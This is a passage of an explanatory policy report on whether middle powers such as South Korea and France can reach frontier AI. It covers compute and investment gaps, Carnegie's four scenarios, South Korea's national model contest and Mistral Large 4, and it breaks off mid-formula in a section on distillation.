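# Can middle powers win the race to advanced AI, and what else could they aim for?

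## Middle powers, frontier AI and what winning would mean

A middle power is a state with real but limited influence on world affairs. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually covers the large or advanced economies other than the United States and China, the two countries whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Countries such as France, Japan, Canada and India can try to build such systems, alone or together, or they can accept that their hospitals, armies and firms will rely on models built elsewhere and bargain over the terms. Which option makes sense depends on money and chips, and on what a government would count as winning.

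### Who counts as a middle power

International-relations scholars have never agreed on which states count as middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria as material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a state's own diplomats describe it. Different criteria lead to different answers. Russia, for example, ranks eighth by nominal GDP, and Tiido's *Rising powers in the wake of America's decline* attributes its international weight mainly to its territory, armed forces and nuclear weapons. That makes Russia at least a contender for great-power status, yet lists of AI powers, great or middle, tend to omit it.

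People who write about AI mostly use "middle powers" in a narrower sense, to mean the most advanced economies outside the two countries with frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues think this is too narrow because it leaves out states that matter for other reasons. Among the countries they sampled, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They therefore define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. France and Canada are borderline cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both below 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's Senate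 Bill 53. France would leave the group if Mistral trained a model above that threshold.

The term "middle power" also excludes the least developed states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* reserves it for countries with significant institutional and industrial capacity.

The same names recur in lists of middle powers. *Capability club* (2026), from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), names the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Others add Taiwan. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described all the signatories, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as arguably middle powers. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*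 uses the term "bridge powers" instead.

### What they would be competing for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier laboratories expect "scaling laws" to keep holding, meaning that performance will keep rising at predictable rates as developers increase data, model size and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Segal adds that this is not a given and that other researchers are more sceptical.

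In AI, compute means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity behind them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Chips are used to train models and then to run them, which is called inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training is a large fixed cost, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

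A country with modest means can run an AI model without developing one. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, and run it on local machines. Governments would disagree about whether this counts as sovereign AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the phrase for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. That standard is much easier to meet than control of every layer, from minerals and chips to models and applications. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China across all these layers.

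### Three meanings of winning

In the plainest sense, winning means building the best model in the world. Benchmark tables record this contest, and a developer can hold first place for a few weeks before a competitor takes it.

A second meaning is parity, which means having models as good as the best, or near enough. The Oxford Martin School's blueprint calls for bridge powers to reach the frontier and then track it, or even pass it. The natural measure of parity is the frontier lag, the time by which a developer's best model trails the world's best. Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a non-profit that works on AI risk. A company that aims to stay roughly that far behind, and never to lead, is a fast follower. Whether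 a six-month lag is tolerable depends on the use. It hardly matters for summarising tax forms, but it could matter a great deal for a bank whose attackers have the newer model.

The third meaning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all other states. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of world GDP and has military power to match. No middle power has a plausible route to such an advantage, so their concern is whether anyone else will gain one and how they would fare if that happened.

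It is not entirely clear how a lead in AI models would turn into domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the leader must lead on, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. History partly supports his doubts. OpenAI observes that general-purpose technologies and slow shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, made for merchant shipping, let European navies reach nations that had been safe from them.

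Middle powers have a direct stake in the answer. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* sets out the military view first: if advanced AI decides wars, its owner will guard it jealously, from third countries too. If its value is mainly economic, AI Frontiers argues, a lead pays off only as the technology spreads through the economy and ideally to allies. A leader of that kind wants customers. (Whether Washington and Beijing are in fact racing for a decisive lead is a separate dispute.)

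### The resource gap

For the first two meanings the obstacle is material, and large.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | October 2025 | nearly 75% | 15% | Europe 5% | *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* |
| US compute as a multiple of China's | late 2026 | about 16 times | – | – | 80,000 Hours |
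| Private AI investment | 2025 | about $286bn | $12.4bn | – | Brookings |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 2026, expected | over $700bn | – | – | Brookings |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | Brookings |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 2025 | 13, both countries together | see left | 87 with origins or jobs elsewhere | *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* |

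The October 2025 compute shares of 75% and 15% make a ratio of five to one, but 80,000 Hours gives sixteen to one about a year later. The gap may have tripled in that time, but it seems more likely that the two counts measure different things. The discrepancy matters little for a middle power. ECFR puts around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity in the two countries, which agrees with the October 2025 shares and leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

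The Chinese investment figure leaves out much state-directed money, so the true ratio is smaller than the 23 to 1 the table implies. Much, but not all, of the American capital spending goes to AI-related infrastructure. Planned European investment is still much smaller. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. It is offering up to €10bn of public money and hopes private investors will add at least €20bn. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, €30bn is about $35bn, or a twentieth of what five American companies expect to spend in one year.

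That comparison overstates the price of a single model, because those companies are also buying the capacity to serve enormous numbers of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. A rich country could afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new generation of models.

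Model counts measure activity more than quality. The figures in the table come from South Korea's science ministry. Brookings, which reports them, adds that Korean models are not on a par with the best American and Chinese ones. For 2024, ECFR counted 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China combined and 13 from the rest of the world.

Middle powers produce many of the people who build frontier AI, but those people then leave. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* credits the two superpowers with nearly 70% of top-tier AI researchers, while the table shows that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers have ties to other countries. Both figures can be right because the second includes anyone who comes from a third country, such as a French scientist employed in San Francisco. Talent is therefore the resource middle powers could most plausibly win back, if they had the chips and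 salaries to offer.

### Why a lead might feed on itself

The case for urgency depends on the argument that the gap could widen once AI does AI research. If the gap stayed as it is, a middle power could take its time.

Progress in AI depends on people who write code, design experiments and judge the results. If AI systems take over most of that work, the developer with the best AI will also have the best researchers, and can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. They will build a better model sooner, and that model will be better still at research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes, with little hedging, that once AI has automated the key bottlenecks, and if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage can only grow.

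A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. Suppose a developer's speed of progress depends only on its current capability, *A*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). A follower that obeys the same rule and starts six months behind will always reach each level of capability six months after the leader, whatever *f* looks like. But if progress doubles in speed, six months brings as much improvement as a year used to, so the gap in capability doubles. If *f* rises faster than in proportion to *A*, the leader's capability also becomes an ever larger multiple of the follower's.

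So automated research alone makes a given lag more dangerous without making it longer. To lengthen the lag, the leader has to use its advantage, for example by buying up chips, reinvesting higher revenue or denying rivals access.

RAND, the American research institute, has modelled that fuller version, with rival blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. Depending on the conditions, the blocs either converge towards balance or grow so far apart that neither policy changes nor market competition can close the gap. Leading-edge AI that speeds up further AI progress is only one of several routes to the second outcome. A permanent lead is therefore possible under some conditions, which is a weaker claim than "can only grow".

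The argument depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that automation reaches the real bottlenecks. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) points out that research judgement, computing resources and the difficulty of turning benchmark scores into useful systems could all slow progress. The second is that the leader's discoveries stay with the leader, which so far they have not. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and favours tight controls, so it has an interest in that account, but a lag of about six months with a fraction of the compute does need some explanation of this sort. The third is that the leader remains in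 control of what it has built. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States still to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant.

There is now some evidence on the first. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, published an assessment based on internal evidence from Anthropic. Daily Maverick reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate, and thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. This evidence covers one company and one kind of task, and the attribution is uncertain. Nobody has yet shown a cycle of AI improvement that sustains itself without people. But if the rate of progress doubles, staying the same number of months behind means a capability gap twice as large.

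Five days later the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, said it expected AI to outperform leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. Its models may well be wrong, but if they are roughly right, a national programme that takes five years to build its first large data centre will miss the most important period of AI development.

### Carney at Davos

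Middle-power cooperation on AI was a specialist topic until January 2026, when the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about great-power rivalry in general at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said the countries in between could compete with each other for favour or "combine to create a third path with impact". Moreno Bertoldi and Marco Buti, who quote the speech in the Taipei Times, stress that he wanted different coalitions for different issues rather than a single bloc. Within weeks, ECFR had applied the idea to AI and proposed a club of middle powers led by the EU.

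Gideon Rachman, however, argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, November 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Rachman and Carney are both betting on how the technology will develop. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) try to plan without that bet. They build a grid from two variables, the speed of frontier progress and how much more the best systems can do than free or cheap substitutes, which they call the frontier premium. Each of the four resulting worlds (Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage)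 calls for its own strategy.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and it is the scenario in which the self-reinforcing argument proves right. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, laboratories learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States holds its lead in chips, partly through export controls. Washington then has the ability and a reason to ration the best systems. It did something similar in June 2026, when it briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best option for some middle powers in this world is a position in the AI supply chain that they can use to secure continued access, or some other form of interdependence that makes the United States reluctant to shut them out.

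The paper recommends that middle powers seek such leverage in almost every technological future, because it is most valuable in the scenarios where AI threatens them most. Governments can also build sovereign models, pool resources for joint ones, adopt AI faster than others, or back a new technical direction. Where the right choice is unclear, the paper advises keeping options open, gathering information and hedging against the worst futures. It also warns against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

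The paper concedes that the two variables are linked. Progress that comes from ever more compute is likely to be fast and also to favour whoever has the most compute. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that progress is fast, but the premium is harder to estimate. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain. This suggests that the premium is small. It could still be large even if these models are only six months behind, because the abilities a government most wants, in cyber defence for instance, may have appeared in those six months. A finance ministry's choice between a national model and a stake in the chip supply chain therefore rests on an implicit guess about the size of the premium.

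## South Korea's programme to build a national frontier model

South Korea has probably gone further than any other middle power towards building a national model alone. In June 2025 its science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest in which Korean companies build large general-purpose models and the winners get to use government-owned chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* describes the three rounds of selection that followed, a public row over whether the ministry would scrap the contest, and a separate, much larger "frontier" programme. The contest has produced respectable models, but it has not come close to its performance target, and the ministry no longer relies on it to reach the frontier.

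### How the contest worked

The target was 95% of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months, according to *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*, a report in the Seoul daily 세계일보. A team that reached 95% and then stopped improving would fall below the target as soon as a better American or Chinese model appeared.

The ministry chose five teams, led by the internet company Naver's cloud business, NC AI (a games group's AI company), LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop the weakest at intervals and concentrate chips on the rest until two remained. In the first evaluation, on 15 January 2026, it removed Naver Cloud and NC AI, although observers had expected only one team to go. It then opened one extra place to the eliminated teams and new applicants. Naver and NC AI declined to apply, as did Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist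 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). The place went to a small start-up, Motif Technologies.

The ministry changed the scoring for the second evaluation, in August. 세계일보's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* gives the breakdown. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, of which 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests run by an independent evaluation company, and 15 from a Korean state agency's tests. Ten experts awarded 35 points, partly for plans to spread the model through industry. The last 25 came from 49 professional users and 185 members of the public who tried the models.

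The ministry at first withheld the teams' individual totals but published them nine days later, after Motif raised concerns (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). The table shows those totals with the index scores and the reviewers' comments.

| Lead company | Model | Total out of 100 | Index score, August 2026 | What reviewers praised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
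| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 70.6 | above 31 | Mathematics, Korean, wide commercial use |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 69.9 | above 31 | Use in the Daum web portal, work with a Korean chip designer |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 69.0 | above 31 | Reliability and risk management |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 65.8 | 47 | In-house design from the architecture down |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best index score. Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung attributed this to weaker marks for usability and applicability (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). Money Today (2026) called the user evaluation the deciding factor, but Ryu denied that any single category had decided the result. Only four points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, so a technical lead could not offset a large deficit in other categories.

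Dropping the model closest to the frontier makes little sense if the aim is 95% of frontier performance, but it is easier to defend if the aim is a model that Korean companies and ministries will use. By August the ministry seems to have cared more about the second aim, and some academics wanted it to go further. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who proposed using foreign indices only as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the score. He argued that giving them more weight would mean spending the national budget on climbing a foreign leaderboard.

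### What "from scratch" meant

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random parameters and does all the training itself. Another developer can avoid most of the cost of doing this by further training someone else's open-weight model. A developer can also build the language part itself and attach a borrowed component, such as the part that processes images. Nearly every developer also borrows published designs, but this is a weaker kind of reuse because a design contains no learned abilities.

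A state can get a better model sooner by starting from another developer's parameters. But its engineers then skip the most expensive and difficult stage of building a model, and the model inherits whatever the original developer put into it, deliberately or not. These are serious drawbacks for a programme whose purpose is independence.

Naver Cloud was eliminated in the January round amid allegations that it had used foreign technology. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), originality decided the outcome, and the ministry did not take Naver's explanation into account. The ministry gave teams ten days to object, but Naver said it would neither object nor reapply. There was therefore no appeal, which might have forced the ministry to specify how much reuse it allows.

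A later programme, "AI for Everyone", has a more explicit rule. Three consortia led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are building this public chatbot service, which is due on 15 December 2026. At least half of each consortium's model use must come from its own foundation models, designed and trained in Korea, and at least another 30% from models by other Korean companies. Consortia may make limited use of foreign models but get no state money for it. IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays a report by the Korean outlet The Elec, sets out these terms. They specify where design and training must happen but do not cover chips.

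### How large the models are

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, more than any other Korean model. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. LG's Lim Woo-hyung told them the increase in size was unavoidable because small models alone could not narrow the gap with global technology companies. In January, Upstage was planning to expand from about 100 billion parameters to 200 billion and eventually 300 billion.

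The chips supplied by the government could not by themselves have produced a frontier model. Each team received 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second. If each chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training keeps it 40% busy, a thousand chips running for six months (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds) would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly an eighth of the 10²⁶ at which California's law starts to treat a model as frontier. The companies also own chips, so their total training compute could be higher.

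### The frontier lag

The ministry used the Artificial Analysis index to measure progress. The January and August figures are from *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, and the December figures are from the report on "AI for Everyone".

| Month in 2026 | Best model in the world | Best Korean model listed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2, 51 | 32 | 19 |
| August | Claude Opus 5, 63 | Motif 3, 47 | 16 |
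| December, new version of the index | Claude Fable 5.2, 66 | Solar Pro 4, 14 | 52 |

The world's best score rose by 12 points between January and August, or about 1.7 points a month. At that rate, Korea's 16-point gap in August was a lag of a little over nine months, down from about eleven months in January, when the gap was 19 points. Even without assuming a rate, the lag was more than seven months if the index stayed comparable between the two dates, because Motif 3's score of 47 in August was still below the 51 that GPT-5.2 had in January.

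The nine-month estimate is flattering because it is based on Motif, which is no longer in the contest. The ministry said only that the three remaining contestants scored above 31. A model scoring just above 31 would be about nineteen months behind by the same calculation, though a straight-line estimate is unreliable over so long a period. Motif's raw score was 75% of the leader's, and reaching 95% would have required 60 points. If the gap kept narrowing by three points every seven months, it would take about three years to close.

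Chinese developers, by comparison, are about six and a half months behind on 80,000 Hours' broader set of tests. On the August index, Motif 3 ranked tenth among companies' best models and sixth among open-weight models, so anyone could download five higher-ranked models for free.

The December figures look much worse, but they come from a new version of Artificial Analysis's index, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. A.X K2 was scored on both. In August it had at least 31 points when the leader had 63; in December it had 9 when the leader had 66. The new tests evidently include tasks that the Korean models do badly and the leading models do well. Developers may have trained for the old tests, but it is more likely that the old index covered less of what a frontier model can do. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that when the ministry asked Artificial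 Analysis about such training in the summer, Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation or over-fitting.

LG's more recent model does better, at least in LG's own tests. K-EXAONE 2.5, which LG opened to developers in November, beat China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by one or two points on three of four tests of autonomous work. It lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of the four. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 59 to GLM-5.3's 64. 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that the DeepSeek model was a lightweight version. These results therefore do not show that Korea has caught up with China.

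### A second programme with ten times the chips

The ministry's view of the contest changed after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how fast the leaders were moving. In May and June, officials consulted about ten experts from AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale. The contest had divided its chips among several teams, and the experts now advised concentrating them. Asked whether the government had designed the contest badly, Ryu replied, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?"

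The proposed state investment in the resulting frontier programme is 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5bn. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state will invest the money as equity and that private investors must match it. About 3.85 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion is for training data, and 25 billion is for attracting 20 leading researchers from abroad. Even if the new chips were no faster than the B200, 10,000 of them would perform more than 10²⁶ operations within six months.

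Parliament passed the science ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December, with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry expects to pick a lead developer for the frontier project by open tender, perhaps as early as February 2027, and to start work in March. The older contest continues alongside the project, and its final two teams will be known in February. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon first considered giving the frontier project to those two teams, but told parliament he dropped the idea because a jump from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism.

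The goal is now lower than the earlier target of 95%. Ryu told reporters that Korea could not realistically compete on equal terms with America's richest companies but could aim for models nearly as good as the top Chinese open ones (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

The spending figures support his view. The five American companies in Brookings' count expect capital spending of over $700bn in 2026, an average of about $140bn each. Alphabet and Meta, which both train their own models, are among them. Korea's 4.7 trillion won would cover about nine days of spending at that average. The comparison is unfair to Korea, since much of the American money pays for serving customers. The contest itself was far smaller than the Korean total. Renting 1,000 B200s for each of three teams for six months costs about 120 billion won ($89m) in all.

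Private money could enlarge the new programme. An opposition legislator, Park Jeong-ha, spoke of a company with 16 trillion won (about $12bn) in capital, some 11 trillion of it from private investors. Bae said the structure was still undecided. 이 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"* that Bae also warned that resources alone do not produce a Mythos-class model. He said the contest models have 300 billion to one trillion parameters. A frontier model would, by his account, need two to ten trillion, more than any Korean team has yet trained.

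The ministry has also lost some goodwill by changing course. An employee of a start-up in the contest told Segye Ilbo that when policy shifts, the companies that have committed staff and money bear all the risk.

### Britain, Japan and India

Other states have invested differently. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) says Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture-capital firm, taking stakes in companies such as the drug-design firm Isomorphic Labs. Britain had its own frontier laboratory, DeepMind, until Google bought it in 2014 for over $500m, a sale Chatham House regards as a major strategic loss. Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for compute and access to frontier models, and puts public money into Japanese-language models for government services.

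Korea's approach has produced more than those of Britain, Japan and India by the measures the Korean ministry prefers. In August, only the United States, China and South Korea had models on the list of notable AI models for 2026 kept by Epoch AI, an American research organisation. No British, Japanese or Indian model matched Motif 3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Counts of notable models need some care, however. Stanford University's AI Index first listed five South Korean models for 2025. Stanford agreed to raise the number to eight after the ministry asked for a review, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). The extra models may well belong on the list, but other governments may not have asked for a review, which would make the counts harder to compare across countries.

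### What a state gets without parity

The programme's best-supported benefit is skills. Ryu says that a year earlier Korea was severely short of chips and few companies were trying to build their own models. By August four teams had trained models that outscored the main European and Canadian ones. The teams' engineers now know how to run a large training project, and they will keep that knowledge even if their current models become obsolete.

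The Korean language is a weaker reason to build a sovereign model than it seems. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University says that a sovereign model has to fit the country's language and culture, its factories and its security needs. Reviewers did praise A.X K2's Korean. But in LG's own technical report on K-EXAONE 2.0, the model scored lower on expert knowledge in Korean than DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which were built by Chinese developers with more compute.

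In defence, who built a model matters more than how it ranks against others. SK Telecom has tested specialised versions of its model for several fields, including the military. Chatham House advises states that hedge between suppliers to build independence in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and to accept dependence elsewhere. An army can run a foreign open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't need a national model just to keep its data secret. But nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's parameters, so a government may reasonably want to know who trained the model that processes its intelligence reports.

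A national model is also a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts off access. It adds little protection while better open-weight models are free, because Korea could use those instead. If American and Chinese developers stopped releasing them, a model nine months behind, and a team able to improve it, would be worth much more. The programme is therefore partly insurance against the end of open releases, and how much a government should pay for it depends on how likely it thinks they are to end.

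Liu replies that complete self-reliance in AI is an illusion, and she names South Korea and Britain among the countries whose strategies lean towards it. She argues that pursuing self-reliance can make matters worse by turning ordinary trade into a weapon. After Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up domestic suppliers and the regional supply chain fractured. She recommends that such states form small coalitions around complementary strengths.

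The frontier programme's budget supports at least the first half of her argument. About 82% of the proposed 4.7 trillion won goes on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports Washington can restrict. An embargo would stop Korea from training its next model at the same scale, though it would keep the ones it had already trained. At the pace of progress in 2026, a model without a successor falls well behind within a year.

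## Mistral and whether staying close behind is enough

Mistral AI, a company in Paris, is the best-known developer of general-purpose models outside the United States and China. It relies mainly on private investment and paying customers, unlike the Korean contest, which relied heavily on government chips. Its newest model scores far below the best American ones. Mistral promotes the control it gives customers, who can download the model, run it on their own machines and keep it. If that control is worth more than the last few months of progress, a middle power could do well without reaching the frontier, while spending a small fraction of what the leaders spend.

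### Money and chips

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google's DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, two former Meta researchers. In 2025 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML paid €1.3bn for 11% of the company, in a round that valued it at €11.7bn. In September 2026 investors put in another €3bn at a valuation of more than €21bn, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

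Samsung Electronics led the round. Public money came from Luxembourg and from the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose anchor investor is the European Commission, according to Realtid's *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*. Nvidia, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and funds managed by BlackRock also took part, so Mistral has several American shareholders even though it sells independence from America.

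These are small sums by American standards. In June the data firm PitchBook put Mistral's total funding at about $4bn, compared with $186bn for OpenAI and $161bn for Anthropic (reported in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*). Including the September round, Mistral has raised roughly a twenty-fifth of OpenAI's total. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1bn in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Anthropic's was above $65bn by August.

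Mistral trained its current flagship on 3,800 Nvidia accelerators, according to t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026). That is nearly four times as many as the Korean government lent each of its teams. If the chips were as fast as B200s and ran for six months at 40% of capacity, they performed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold for a frontier model. The chip type and the length of the run are guesses, so the actual figure could be above or below the threshold.

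Mistral is getting more chips. It has borrowed $830m for a data centre outside Paris and committed €1.2bn to another in Borlänge, Sweden, which should open in 2027. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* quotes Mensch telling the Financial Times that the September money would bring an amount of compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have". But some of the capacity will serve other companies, including Microsoft, which signed a large deal in July to use Mistral's European data centres.

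### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released its first Large model in February 2024 and its second that July. Large 3 followed in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose (Mistral, 2025). After that Mistral fell behind. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that by October 2026 the company had gone about five months without a major release, and that in August it had begun selling access to GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

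Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion at each step, because it processes each piece of text with just four of its 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, plus one that is always on. Running it therefore takes about a twentieth of the arithmetic that a conventional network of the same size would need. The licence is stricter than before. Customers may adapt the model and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it as a service to others must buy a separate licence (News.at's *Mistral Large 4*).

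The best independent measure is version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same composite that showed the Korean models to be weak in December. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists the French models' scores. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, while the Korean reporting puts it at 66.

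| Model | Developer's country | Score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | 65–66 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | 14 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 5 |

Large 4 is a big improvement on Mistral's previous release and well ahead of the Korean models listed, but it has only 40% of the leader's score. Mistral claims that no Western open-weight model scores higher, and concedes in its documentation that Chinese open models do.

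Large 4's scores vary widely across the four fields that the index weights equally. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists them as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Large 4 is also less of a bargain than it appears from its price list. Mistral (2026) charges $0.70 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.10 for a million of output, but in its stronger setting the model generates so much text that an average task on the index costs $2.06 and takes 15 minutes.

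Mistral's own tests are more favourable. On a benchmark of legal work built by the company Harvey, the preview scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. On DeepSWE, a test of software development, it trailed Astra and two Chinese open models. Mensch said at the launch that "the narrative that Europe cannot compete" was untrue. On the independent index, Europe is competing with other open models and is some way behind the Chinese ones.

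### How a follower keeps up

A fast follower saves money because it can copy the leader's successful experiments without paying for the failed ones.

Published research is the oldest way to do this. For instance, Large 4 combines many small experts with one that is always active, a design similar to one that China's DeepSeek described in a 2024 paper. A paper saves other developers months of trial and error, but they still have to do the training themselves.

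An open-weight model gives a follower more. The follower's engineers can test it, continue its training on their own data, or use it to write practice problems and mark the answers. But they then depend on someone else for the next version. Mensch says this is why Mistral trains its models from scratch. Customers want assurance that they will have a better model in a year, he says, and Mistral can give it only by building that model itself.

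Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, goes furthest. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the follower has the stronger model's weights, it can read off all those probabilities and adjust its own model to minimise

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

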